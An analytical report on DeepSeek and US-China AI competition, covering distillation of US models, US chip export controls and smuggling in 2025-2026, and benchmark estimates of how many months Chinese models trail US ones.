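Chinese officials were less dismissive in private. Reuters reported in November that US officials had raised the issue with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July. According to a US official, the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments.

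### How much of the catching up distillation explains

The same US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed and called distillation one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three spoke anonymously, and neither side gave a calculation to support its view.

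DeepSeek's own experiments show that distillation can be very effective. Fine-tuning a Qwen model on examples generated by R1 gave a much higher AIME score than applying RL directly to a Qwen model of the same size. A developer with access to a stronger model's outputs can therefore skip much of the work. But the distilled model was still weaker than R1, which DeepSeek had to build first.

US officials have also acknowledged that distillation has limits. In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused foreign companies of industrial-scale distillation, but the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) reports him as saying that they cannot replicate the full capabilities of US models. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) paraphrases him as saying that the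 copies appear to match US models at a fraction of the cost. If so, benchmark scores may make the US lead look smaller than it is.

To measure how much distillation contributed, someone would have to train a leading Chinese model twice, with and without the outputs of US models, and compare the results. Counting exchanges cannot replace that experiment, because 13 million exchanges might yield much useful training data or mostly duplicates.

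### What follows for the two readings of R1

If distillation was important to R1, DeepSeek depended on US companies to build the teacher models first. That would support Amodei's view of the company as a follower, although in his January 2025 essay he took no position on distillation and accepted DeepSeek's account of its training. Dependence also limits how far a company can get by distillation. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying on it too much could leave developers waiting for others' breakthroughs. Marcus's prediction of short-lived leads would still stand, however, because distillation lets followers copy a new capability soon after its release.

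The same finding would weaken the case for relying on chip controls alone. A Chinese company that queries Claude is using chips it could never have bought. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation appeals to developers short of computing power because they can use the result of one expensive query repeatedly. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, describes distillation as a way around the export controls.

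Anthropic instead argued that people had mistaken copied abilities for proof that innovation could defeat the controls, and that the controls also limit large-scale distillation because it requires advanced chips. The first point is reasonable to the extent that copying occurred. The second applies to long RL runs in which a US model grades the answers, but much less to fine-tuning, which takes little computation. To protect a lead from that kind of copying, US companies would have to control who uses their models and what those users see. The three agencies recommended monitoring accounts, sharing information between companies and subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. Altering answers could also give worse results to customers who are wrongly suspected.

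If distillation contributed little, DeepSeek's engineers deserve more credit for R1, and how quickly they came close to o1's performance is better evidence that Chinese companies can develop leading methods themselves. That would support the view that the US lead in research had become small. It would not show that chip controls had failed, because DeepSeek could be excellent at research and still lack the chips to use its methods on the largest scale. But blocking DeepSeek's access to US models would do little to slow it down.

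## US chip policy and DeepSeek's access to chips, 2025 to 2026

After R1, Amodei wanted the United States to keep more chips from China, while Huang wanted to sell China more. Between April 2025 and November 2026, the US government tightened its chip rules twice and loosened them twice. DeepSeek took 16 months to replace V3 with a new base model. It seems to have started work on that model using Nvidia chips that nobody could legally ship to China without a US licence.

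### The H20 and H200 decisions

The reasons that officials gave for the four main decisions had little to do with DeepSeek.

| Date | Decision | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Nvidia needs a licence to sell the H20 to China | The chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer |
| July 2025 | The government will grant H20 licences | Chinese developers should stay dependent on US technology; a trade deal over rare-earth magnets |
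| December 2025 | Nvidia may sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers | US jobs and revenue for the government |
| November 2026 | Data centres abroad need a licence to rent large amounts of US computing power to Chinese companies | Renting let companies get round the limits on buying chips |

Amodei, Warren and Hawley had all asked for a ban on the H20 after R1, and the April 2025 licence requirement came closest to that. But the worry about supercomputers predated R1 and had shaped the 2022 rule. Members of Congress were the ones citing DeepSeek, and the House committee published its report on the company on 16 April, the day after Nvidia told investors about the requirement.

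Three months later the government changed course. Nvidia announced on 14 July that officials had assured it of licences for the H20. Lutnick, by then commerce secretary, said on CNBC that he wanted Chinese developers to get "addicted" to American technology. In January he had promised senators stronger controls, but his reasoning now resembled Huang's in treating China's dependence on US chips as an advantage worth keeping. In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales to China.

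On 8 December 2025 Trump went further, announcing that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China, with the US government taking 25%. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips stayed off limits. The H200 does AI calculations as fast as the H100 and far faster than the H20, and it has full-speed links between chips. For the first time since October 2022, China could buy a top Nvidia chip that the company had not slowed down to satisfy the export rules, although by then it was a generation old.

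Even when Washington allowed sales of H20s and H200s, their supply to China also depended on Beijing. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 analysis of US technology controls, describes Beijing as trying to forgo US chips to become self-reliant. A shortage in China was therefore not always the result of US policy.

One US measure did name DeepSeek, but it concerned data security. In October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security told federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems. People's Daily's *Washington issues penalty tickets in vain while staring at DeepSeek's taillights* (2026), an editorial from the Global Times, replied that the ban had done nothing to slow Chinese models. This is to be expected, because DeepSeek can train its models without US government customers.

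### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

Chinese companies could rent chips in Malaysia or Singapore that they could not import. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggested in May that Washington might have left this gap open on purpose, because renting let the US government see what Chinese companies were doing, kept customers for US cloud services and left access that Washington could later threaten to cut off. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*, that model drew attention to the gap, and by August a US agency was mapping how Chinese companies rented Nvidia chips overseas. Kimi K3, rather than R1, therefore seems to have prompted the review.

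The rule followed on 15 November. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes it as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, although the Bureau belongs to the Commerce Department. The title uses "super intelligence" because an executive order had replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with it. The announcement, which does not mention DeepSeek, says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing restrictions.

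The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the text of the rule, requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre that will provide a "significant" amount of computing power to companies with headquarters in China or certain other countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, puts the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance. One chip's score is its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. For an H800 working with 8-bit numbers, that gives

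2,000 × 8 = 16,000

The threshold therefore equals about 750 H800s or H100s. DeepSeek's cluster for V3 would have scored about 33 million, well above the threshold. A Chinese company can still rent enough chips for experiments without triggering the licence requirement, but not enough to repeat V3's training in two months.

The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is a US company that meets reporting conditions. It exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media. The rule makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to use foreign factories. It also formally repeals the Biden administration's diffusion rule, which the government had never enforced.

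Data centres that already served Chinese companies on this scale had 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. The rule therefore came too late to affect any model that DeepSeek released before December 2026. It may also leave Chinese companies able to rent chips inside the United States. As the Carnegie Endowment had pointed out, a sale to a US company operating there is not an export, so the Bureau has few ways to control who rents those chips.

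### The delayed successor to R1

DeepSeek had planned to release R1's successor, commonly called R2, in about May 2025. In August the Financial Times reported that trouble with Huawei's Ascend chips was the main reason for the delay. According to the newspaper's sources, Chinese officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train on Ascend chips instead of Nvidia's. Huawei sent a team of engineers to help, but DeepSeek still could not complete a successful training run. It went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept Huawei's for inference (running the finished model).

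DeepSeek meanwhile kept improving V3, releasing V3.1 in August 2025 and V3.2 that December. According to the company's technical report, *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the only architectural change from the last version of V3.1 was an attention mechanism that uses a selection of earlier tokens instead of all of them. DeepSeek released V4, its next base model, in April 2026.

If the Financial Times was right, US controls contributed to the delay only indirectly. DeepSeek had trained V3 on Nvidia chips and could have tried to use them again, but Chinese officials wanted it to use domestic ones. Without the controls, the officials might have pressed less hard, though China had wanted its own chips before 2022. The same article also attributed the delay to data labelling that took longer than expected and to Liang's dissatisfaction with the model's progress.

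V4 was also difficult to develop. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two new attention methods, a new way of passing information between layers and a different algorithm for adjusting the parameters. An earlier form of one of these ideas had made training unstable, and DeepSeek had to modify it. A company with plenty of chips could have tested such changes faster, but it would still have needed time to get them right.

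Moonshot, which worked under the same US rules as DeepSeek, released Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026. A general shortage of chips in China therefore cannot by itself explain why DeepSeek took 16 months to replace V3. DeepSeek may have had fewer chips than Moonshot, come under more official pressure to use Huawei's chips after R1 made it famous, or chosen a more ambitious design.

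### Limited computation in V3.2 and V4

DeepSeek itself provides better evidence of a shortage. *DeepSeek-V3.2* attributes the model's narrower knowledge of the world to "fewer total training FLOPs" than the leading closed models had. It also lists three weaknesses of open models: too little computation after pretraining, inefficient handling of long texts, and poorer performance as agents. To address the first, DeepSeek raised its budget for this later training to more than 10% of the pretraining cost, from about 6% for R1. The company was still serving customers on H800s more than two years after the United States banned their sale to China.

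These statements do not prove that DeepSeek was unable to get more chips. V3.2 was built on V3's pretraining, so most of its computation dated from 2024. DeepSeek could have fallen behind in total FLOP because it had not finished a new base model, for whatever reason.

V4 shows how much computation DeepSeek could use when it did start again. The larger version, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which it uses 49 billion for each token, and DeepSeek pretrained it on 33 trillion tokens. By the formula that Epoch AI used for V3, this took about

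6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That is three times as much as V3 but about a third of Epoch AI's estimate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had trained roughly two years earlier. Both figures are rough, but DeepSeek was clearly training on a smaller scale than Amodei had expected leading companies to reach by then.

At the speed of V3's training, V4-Pro would have taken about 160 days to train on 2,048 H800s, or about 54 days on 6,000. DeepSeek could therefore have trained it on older chips, but this would have severely limited its other work. The leaked transcript of Liang's meeting with investors implies that the company had the equivalent of fewer than 10,000 H100s in early 2026. A two-month run would have used more than half of them, when DeepSeek also needed chips for experiments and customers. A chip shortage could plausibly delay a model in this way even when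 a company has enough chips for the final run.

V4's design also saves computation. With a text of a million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27% of the operations V3.2 would need for each new token, and 10% of the space for stored data. Brookings could cite this as further innovation under scarcity, but CSIS's objection that every developer wants such savings also applies.

### The chips behind V4

In November 2026 Will DePue examined the published weights of Chinese models for signs of the hardware that created them. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* explains that a developer fills a new network with random numbers before training, and traces of those numbers survive in the finished weights. Their pattern depends partly on how many processor cores the chip has. DePue searched for the combination of chip layout and starting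 seed that would reproduce the traces.

V3 matched Nvidia's Hopper generation, as DeepSeek had disclosed. V4-Pro matched a Blackwell chip with 152 cores, the GB200 or GB300. The smaller V4-Flash matched one with 148 cores, the B200 or B300, and DePue reproduced that result on a real Blackwell chip. Exporting any of these chips to China requires a US licence, and nobody has reported one. The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had publicly named their hardware. Across roughly 6 trillion combinations, the best match expected by chance was about 8 standard deviations above random variation. The strongest evidence for each of the six Chinese models matched to Blackwell chips ranged from 49 to 1,385 standard deviations.

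This is strong evidence that DeepSeek created V4's starting weights on Blackwell chips, but weaker evidence that it trained V4 on them. The company could have created the weights on one machine and trained them on another, although that would be odd. DePue estimates that V4-Pro would have needed 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwell chips for two to three months, with a range of 750 to 6,000 chips.

This conclusion fits a change in V4's design, which drops V3's limit of four machines per token. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, a link can keep up with the arithmetic if it carries 1 gigabyte per second for every 6.1 trillion operations per second. An H800 at full speed would therefore need about 325 gigabytes per second, but the links on DeepSeek's H800s had carried only 160 within a machine and 50 between machines. V4's design thus suits chips with faster links. However, chips rarely run at full speed, and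 DeepSeek attributes the change to a better way of dividing up the work.

None of this shows where the chips were. US officials had already alleged that DeepSeek was using Blackwell chips, but it could have obtained smuggled ones or rented them abroad, which the November rule had not yet restricted. Unemployment Labs leaves open whether anyone broke the law.

V4 can run on both Nvidia and Huawei chips. DeepSeek tested its system for distributing tokens among experts on both kinds of chip and found that it made inference 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as the usual methods. The code it published for this system was for Nvidia chips.

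### Training on Huawei chips

By the middle of 2026, a team led by Huawei had used a cluster of about 1,000 Ascend 910C chips to adjust all of V4-Pro's parameters in post-training, the fine-tuning and RL that follow pretraining, according to James (2026) in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) is the technical paper on this work. The result shows that Ascend chips can train a very large model for a while. But pretraining takes far more computation, and a failure weeks into the run is much more expensive. Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*, wrote that Chinese chipmakers had succeeded with inference but still struggled with training.

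DeepSeek may next attempt a full training run on Huawei chips. Its V5 model will use Huawei's Ascend 950 as the main training chip in 2027, according to Li's *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (2026). TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) traces the news to a Chinese business daily that cited several people in the industry. DeepSeek reportedly tried much the same thing in 2025 and failed, so the plan alone is weak evidence that the chips are ready.

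The software has improved since then. On 30 September 2026 DeepSeek released Ascend versions of six of its programming tools. In *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis, Shan and Patel (2026) write that Huawei supplies hardware to DeepSeek, which "cannot buy the compute it needs", and DeepSeek supplies the models and engineering that make the hardware useful. CSIS had feared in early 2025 that DeepSeek's engineers would give Huawei this help. Shan and Patel expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei by 2027 or 2028.

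Huawei's chips remain much weaker than Nvidia's. David Feith of the Hudson Institute estimates that Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and that the ratio could reach 17 by 2027. He also considers Huawei's new Ascend 950PR to be behind the H100, which Nvidia released in 2022. DeepSeek would therefore need many more Huawei chips for the same training run, and more links between them.

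### How the January 2025 arguments held up

The policy changed too often for any of the forecasts about the controls to be tested properly. China could buy H20s until April 2025, was cut off for three months, and then could buy them again. From December it could buy H200s under licence. Throughout, Chinese companies could rent chips abroad that they were not allowed to import.

Amodei's claim that smugglers could not move chips on a very large scale now looks weaker. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, another SemiAnalysis article, estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power ended up in China. Including its share of the server and cooling, a chip draws roughly 1.4 to 2 kilowatts, depending on the generation. The estimate therefore implies roughly 750,000 to 1.1 million chips, close to the number that Amodei thought might be physically hard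 to move. Outsiders cannot fully check the figure because it comes from SemiAnalysis's own data, but if it is roughly right, chips got past the controls on a scale that he had considered unlikely. He could fairly reply that the government had not enforced the controls as he recommended.

Events also weakened the opposite argument, that efficient software had made large numbers of chips unnecessary. In February 2025, Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* described how R1 had encouraged people who believed this. But by December DeepSeek was blaming some of V3.2's weaknesses on a lack of computation, and in 2026 it apparently used the newest Nvidia chips it could find, which it would have had little reason to do if chips had stopped mattering.

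Huang's prediction has some support. The Cipher Brief argues that the controls pushed Chinese companies into self-reliance, and DeepSeek's work with Huawei is a good example. But DeepSeek and Huawei worked together more closely after the United States allowed sales of the H20 and H200 again. Contrary to what Lutnick had hoped, renewed access to Nvidia chips did not stop DeepSeek from preparing to switch away from them. By then Chinese buyers had seen how quickly Washington could change the rules, so even a permanent relaxation might not have won back their trust.

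### Rhodium Group's two camps and the compute gap

By December 2026 the same disagreement had shifted to what AI would do next. Rhodium Group frames it as a dispute about recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. Anthropic and its allies think this could soon give the leader a decisive advantage, so the United States should use its lead in computing power while it has one. They also argue that the United States can slow its own development for safety only if China slows down too, as Amodei told ChinaTalk in 2025. Huang and others expect self-improvement to be one more step in ordinary progress. They think tighter controls would speed up China's self-reliance and waste a chance to keep it dependent on US chips.

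Rhodium Group estimated how each policy would change the compute gap, which is the computing power installed in the United States divided by the total available to Chinese companies. In the transactional scenario, the US government lets Chinese companies rent chips through large US cloud providers. In the enforcement scenario, it restricts renting, stops smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences, which raises the gap from 6x to 12x in 2027.

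| Policy | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030 if Chinese chip production grows slowly | Gap in 2030 if it grows fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7x | 5x | 3x |
| Enforcement | 12x | 17x | 5x |

Enforcement gives the United States a larger lead in every column, but how much larger by 2030 depends on how fast Chinese factories increase their output. If output grows slowly, the lead is 17x with enforcement and 5x without it, compared with 5x and 3x if output grows fast.

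These comparisons assume that US policy does not affect how fast Chinese production grows, which Huang disputes. If he is right, and enforcement leads to fast growth while open trade leads to slow growth, the gap in 2030 is 5x under either policy. Enforcement would then lose the United States the sales without gaining it a lasting advantage, but it would still produce a larger lead in 2027. Someone who expects the critical period to come that early, as Amodei does, could accept Huang's whole account of Chinese industry and still prefer enforcement.

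A compute gap also differs from a lag between models. If the cost of a given capability falls fourfold a year, as Amodei estimated, doubling the gap from 6x to 12x adds about six months to the lag. Even this estimate assumes that each country puts the same share of its chips into its best model, whereas companies use most of their chips to serve customers.

Rhodium Group considers neither scenario the most likely. It expects fear of Chinese retaliation and shifts in who has influence in the White House to keep the government from committing fully to either policy, while Beijing continues to pursue self-reliance. Congress could still force a choice between the two policies. The American Action Forum lists several proposals to close gaps in the controls, including the Remote Access Security Act and the Chip Security Act.

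## The measured gap between Chinese and US models, from R1 to December 2026

In early 2025, people estimated the US lead by comparing a few pairs of models. Since then, several groups have tested dozens of Chinese and US models on common sets of tasks. Their results show fairly well how far behind R1 was and whether the lag grew afterwards. But their estimates of the lag in 2026 range from under two months to about eight, mostly because they tested different skills and counted from different dates.

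### R1's lag

Measuring a lag in months requires a common scale of capability and a list of release dates. The lag is the time between a Chinese model's release and the release of the first US model that scored as high.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks into a single scale. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) that a statistical procedure estimates how hard each benchmark is, how sharply its scores rise with capability, and how capable each model is. It chooses the values that together best predict the observed results, so models can be compared even if they took different tests. The scale fixes the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

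In the data that Epoch AI used in September 2026, R1 scores 139.72 and o1 scores 142.67, a difference of 2.95 points. The best US score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, 2.95 points take

2.95 / 14 × 365 ≈ 77 days

The version of o1 that Epoch AI tested came out 34 days before R1. Adding the two gives 111 days, or a little over three and a half months.

This calculation assumes that o1 was on the trend, but o1 was about 1.6 points above it. R1's score also fell between the scores of two US releases, so the result depends on which release the count starts from.

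| Method, using ECI scores | Counting from | R1's lag |
|---|---|---|
| First US model to score as high as R1 (o1) | 17 December 2024 | 34 days |
| Trend line through the US records | 14 November 2024 | 67 days |
| Back from o1 at 14 points a year | 1 October 2024 | 111 days |
| Last US record that R1 had beaten (o1-mini) | 12 September 2024 | 130 days |

R1 was released 34 days after the first US model that outperformed it and 130 days after the best US model it outperformed, so its lag was between one month and a little over four months.

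Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, also found a lag of 130 days, using a different scale, the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, and measuring from the first closed model that scored at least as high as R1. Counting back 130 days from R1's release gives 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini. The last row of the table gives the same lag for the opposite reason. On Raschka's scale, a model released that day was already as good as R1, whereas on the ECI, R1 is four points better than o1-preview. R1 also did far better than o1-preview on the 2024 AIME. The preview was probably the weaker model, which makes 130 days an upper limit on R1's lag.

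### How long Chinese developers took to match US records

Epoch AI's data also show how long it took a Chinese model to equal each new US record. The table covers every US record since September 2024 that a Chinese model had equalled by mid-August 2026, when the data end.

| US record | Released | First Chinese model to score as high | Released | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 12 September 2024 | DeepSeek R1 | 20 January 2025 | 4.3 |
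| o1 | 17 December 2024 | Alibaba Qwen3 Thinking | 25 July 2025 | 7.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31 March 2025 | Alibaba Qwen3 Thinking | 25 July 2025 | 3.8 |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | Moonshot Kimi K2.5 | 27 January 2026 | 9.4 |
| o3-pro | 10 June 2025 | Moonshot Kimi K2.5 | 27 January 2026 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | Z.ai GLM-5.1 | 7 April 2026 | 8.0 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 7 October 2025 | Z.ai GLM-5.1 | 7 April 2026 | 6.0 |
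| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | Alibaba Qwen3.7-Max | 19 May 2026 | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | Moonshot Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 7.1 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February 2026 | Moonshot Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 5.3 |

With one exception, Chinese developers took longer to match the US records of 2025 than DeepSeek had taken to pass o1-mini with R1. The lag peaked at more than nine months with o3, then fell to between five and seven months. OpenAI had announced o3 four months before releasing it, and measured from the announcement, the lag was 13 months, three times as long as DeepSeek had taken to pass o1-mini.

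Small differences in score can change the measured lag a lot. Kimi K2 Thinking came within a point of o3 in November 2025, and counting that as a tie cuts the lag for o3 from 9.4 months to 6.7. The scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI gives Kimi K3 157.3 points, with a 90% interval from 154.7 to 159.7. If its score is at the bottom of that interval, the first US model to score as high was seven months old. If it is at the top, that model was less than three months old. The rise in the lag during 2025 is large enough to be real, but the fall from six or seven months to five might not be.

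R1 is the only DeepSeek model in the table. When DeepSeek released V4-Pro on 24 April 2026, Moonshot and Z.ai already had models with higher scores, and DeepSeek's lag behind US models had grown more than China's overall.

Epoch AI calculated that Chinese models trailed US models by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025. For each day, it took the best Chinese model available and counted how long the US had had a better one, treating scores within one point as equal. The longest gap, 14 months, ended in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4. The shortest was four months, which matches the 130 days between o1-mini and R1. A daily average is usually higher than the lag on the day a new Chinese model comes out, because the lag grows each day until the next Chinese release.

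Epoch AI found that from January to May 2026 the best open-weight models from any country were four months behind the best closed ones on average, slightly more than the three months it had found for 2023 to October 2025. But it counted an open-weight model as having caught up unless the older closed model was better by a statistically significant margin. If the open-weight model had to score higher, the lag was six months. This stricter rule fits the scores better, because the average difference was 8 points, or about seven months of progress at 14 points a year. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* cites outside data for a gap of four to eight months between open and closed models.

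These figures are a reasonable proxy for the Chinese lag because most leading Chinese models are open-weight and the best US ones are closed. There are exceptions, since Alibaba, for example, kept the weights of Qwen3-Max private, and a few US companies publish theirs. According to Raschka, the best US open-weight model in December 2026, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind the best closed model to have reached its score, twice the lag of the best Chinese open-weight model.

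### CAISI's tests of DeepSeek and Kimi

The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published its first evaluation of Chinese models on 30 September 2025. It compared R1, R1's May 2025 update and V3.1 with four US models on 19 benchmarks, some of which CAISI had built and kept private. The best US model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark, and solved over 20% more tasks in software engineering and hacking. CAISI did not convert the results into a gap in months.

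CAISI added Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking to its evaluations in December 2025. It called the model the most capable from China at its release, but only a modest improvement on V3.1. The gap was uneven, as the scores (in per cent) show.

| Test | R1 | V3.1 | Kimi K2 Thinking | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking) | 16.7 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 73.5 |
| CVE-Bench (hacking) | 26.7 | 36.7 | 50.5 | 65.6 |
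| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 25.4 | 54.8 | 56.2 | 63.0 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 58.3 | 77.6 | 84.3 | 91.9 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 75.0 | 86.2 | 93.1 | 91.8 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 72.6 | 79.3 | 83.8 | 86.9 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 87.5 | 89.0 | 89.3 | 89.8 |

On Cybench, GPT-5 solved almost twice as many tasks as either of the newer Chinese models. On general knowledge, all four models scored nearly the same, and Kimi K2 Thinking had the highest score on one of the mathematics tests, so anyone who looked only at examinations would have thought that China had caught up by late 2025.

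CAISI's score for R1 on repairing software is about half the 49% that DeepSeek reported on the same benchmark. CAISI says its results on this benchmark tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because the instructions, surrounding software and token limits differ. Such scores are comparable only when the same evaluator has tested all the models.

CAISI first gave a lag in months for V4-Pro. On 1 May 2026 CAISI (2026) reported that the model was about eight months behind the US frontier. It used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates students' ability and the difficulty of exam questions at the same time. Here the AI models are the students. Model i has a capability θᵢ, task j has a difficulty δⱼ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

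pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

If a model's capability θ equals a task's difficulty δ, the model succeeds half the time. CAISI found the values of θ and δ that best fit the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, giving equal weight to hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It then converted θ into points, so that each additional 200 points roughly triples a model's odds of solving a task. DeepSeek's V4-Pro scored 800, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260.

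GPT-5.5's 460-point lead over V4-Pro means its odds of solving a task are about 14 times V4-Pro's. If V4-Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time. Their success rates are almost the same on very easy or very hard tasks, because both models succeed or both fail. The eight-month gap is based on release dates, since V4-Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released in August 2025.

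DeepSeek's own account was more favourable. On the benchmarks it chose to publish, V4-Pro was about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. DeepSeek still estimated that its model was three to six months behind, which suggests it did not think these results fully reflected the gap.

The disagreement comes mostly from tests that DeepSeek had not reported. V4-Pro scored 97% on a mathematics competition where GPT-5.5 scored 100%, and 90% on graduate-level science questions against 96%. But it scored 44% against 78% on PortBench, CAISI's private test of rewriting programs in another language, and 46% against 79% on a set of abstract puzzles whose answers are not public. Developers can tune their models to public tests, deliberately or not, more easily than to private ones. Epoch AI reports that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, so its figures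 may understate the lag. But CAISI's private tests measured different skills from its public ones, so the low scores do not prove that DeepSeek had tuned V4-Pro to the public benchmarks. The model may have been weaker at long programming tasks and unfamiliar puzzles.

### The criticism of CAISI

The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggested that CAISI probably had a political agenda. Its main evidence was CAISI's chart showing the gap widening over time, while the gap had stayed roughly constant on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a private testing company.

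The suspicion is understandable because CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, and when it published its first evaluation of DeepSeek, Commerce Secretary Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". In its V4-Pro report, CAISI stated that it had committed to its benchmarks in advance and had not picked them for their results. An advance commitment rules out dropping the tests on which V4-Pro did well, but not choosing subjects in which Chinese models were already known to be weak. Outsiders also cannot check the private tests.

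Epoch AI's scores give the eight-month estimate stronger support. The private research group uses a different set of benchmarks from CAISI but also places V4-Pro beside GPT-5, with ECI scores of 149.2 and 150.0. A stronger Chinese model, GLM-5.1, had passed GPT-5 only 17 days earlier, which also gives a lag of eight months. CAISI also published a result that favoured DeepSeek, finding V4-Pro cheaper than a comparable OpenAI model on five of seven benchmarks. CAISI's figure for V4-Pro therefore looks sound, but the widening trend it reported is less secure because the best Chinese models improved quickly over the next three months.

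### Hacking skills

The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was four to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking. Open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had been six to ten months behind.

The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6, which was four months older. The higher figure comes from simulated computer networks in which the model has to carry out a whole attack by itself. One network requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far on these networks as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older, and V4-Pro did worse than another Claude model released seven months before it. Open-weight models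 thus lagged further on long tasks than on short ones, although UK AISI considers the evidence from the networks weaker because it has only a few of them.

UK AISI also warned against extrapolating from the improvement. In April 2026, two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had made some of the largest advances in hacking the institute had ever measured. GLM-5.2 had caught up only with models that preceded those two.

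Kimi K3, the next Chinese model, made up part of the difference. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it reached step 17 of the 32 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best US models. It completed the attack once in ten attempts. On a separate test with 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, the best US models achieved the most serious kind of break-in for about 20 of the flaws and Kimi K3 for none. UK AISI and CAISI did not convert these results into a lag in months. Kimi K3 was further behind in hacking than the discussion of its release suggested.

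### Kimi K3 and the claim that the lead had gone

Axios published *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) the day after Kimi K3's release. Kimi K3 had beaten Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a test of building web pages, and had placed above Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, in a general ranking. Axios contrasted these results with the estimates of a six-to-twelve-month US lead that had reassured US officials.

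Bloomberg Intelligence put the performance gap between Chinese and US models at 6% in June, down from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year (*China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, 2026). Stanford University's AI Index put it at 2.7%. In October, the state newspaper China Daily reported a gap of about 3% (*China narrowing AI gap with US*, 2026).

Percentage gaps like these do not convert into months of lag, because they depend on how hard the tests are. In CAISI's results, V4-Pro scored 3% lower than GPT-5.5 on the mathematics competition and 44% lower on PortBench. As leading models approach full marks on a test, the percentage gap shrinks even if the lag does not. A gap of 3% may mean that China has nearly caught up or that the tests have become too easy.

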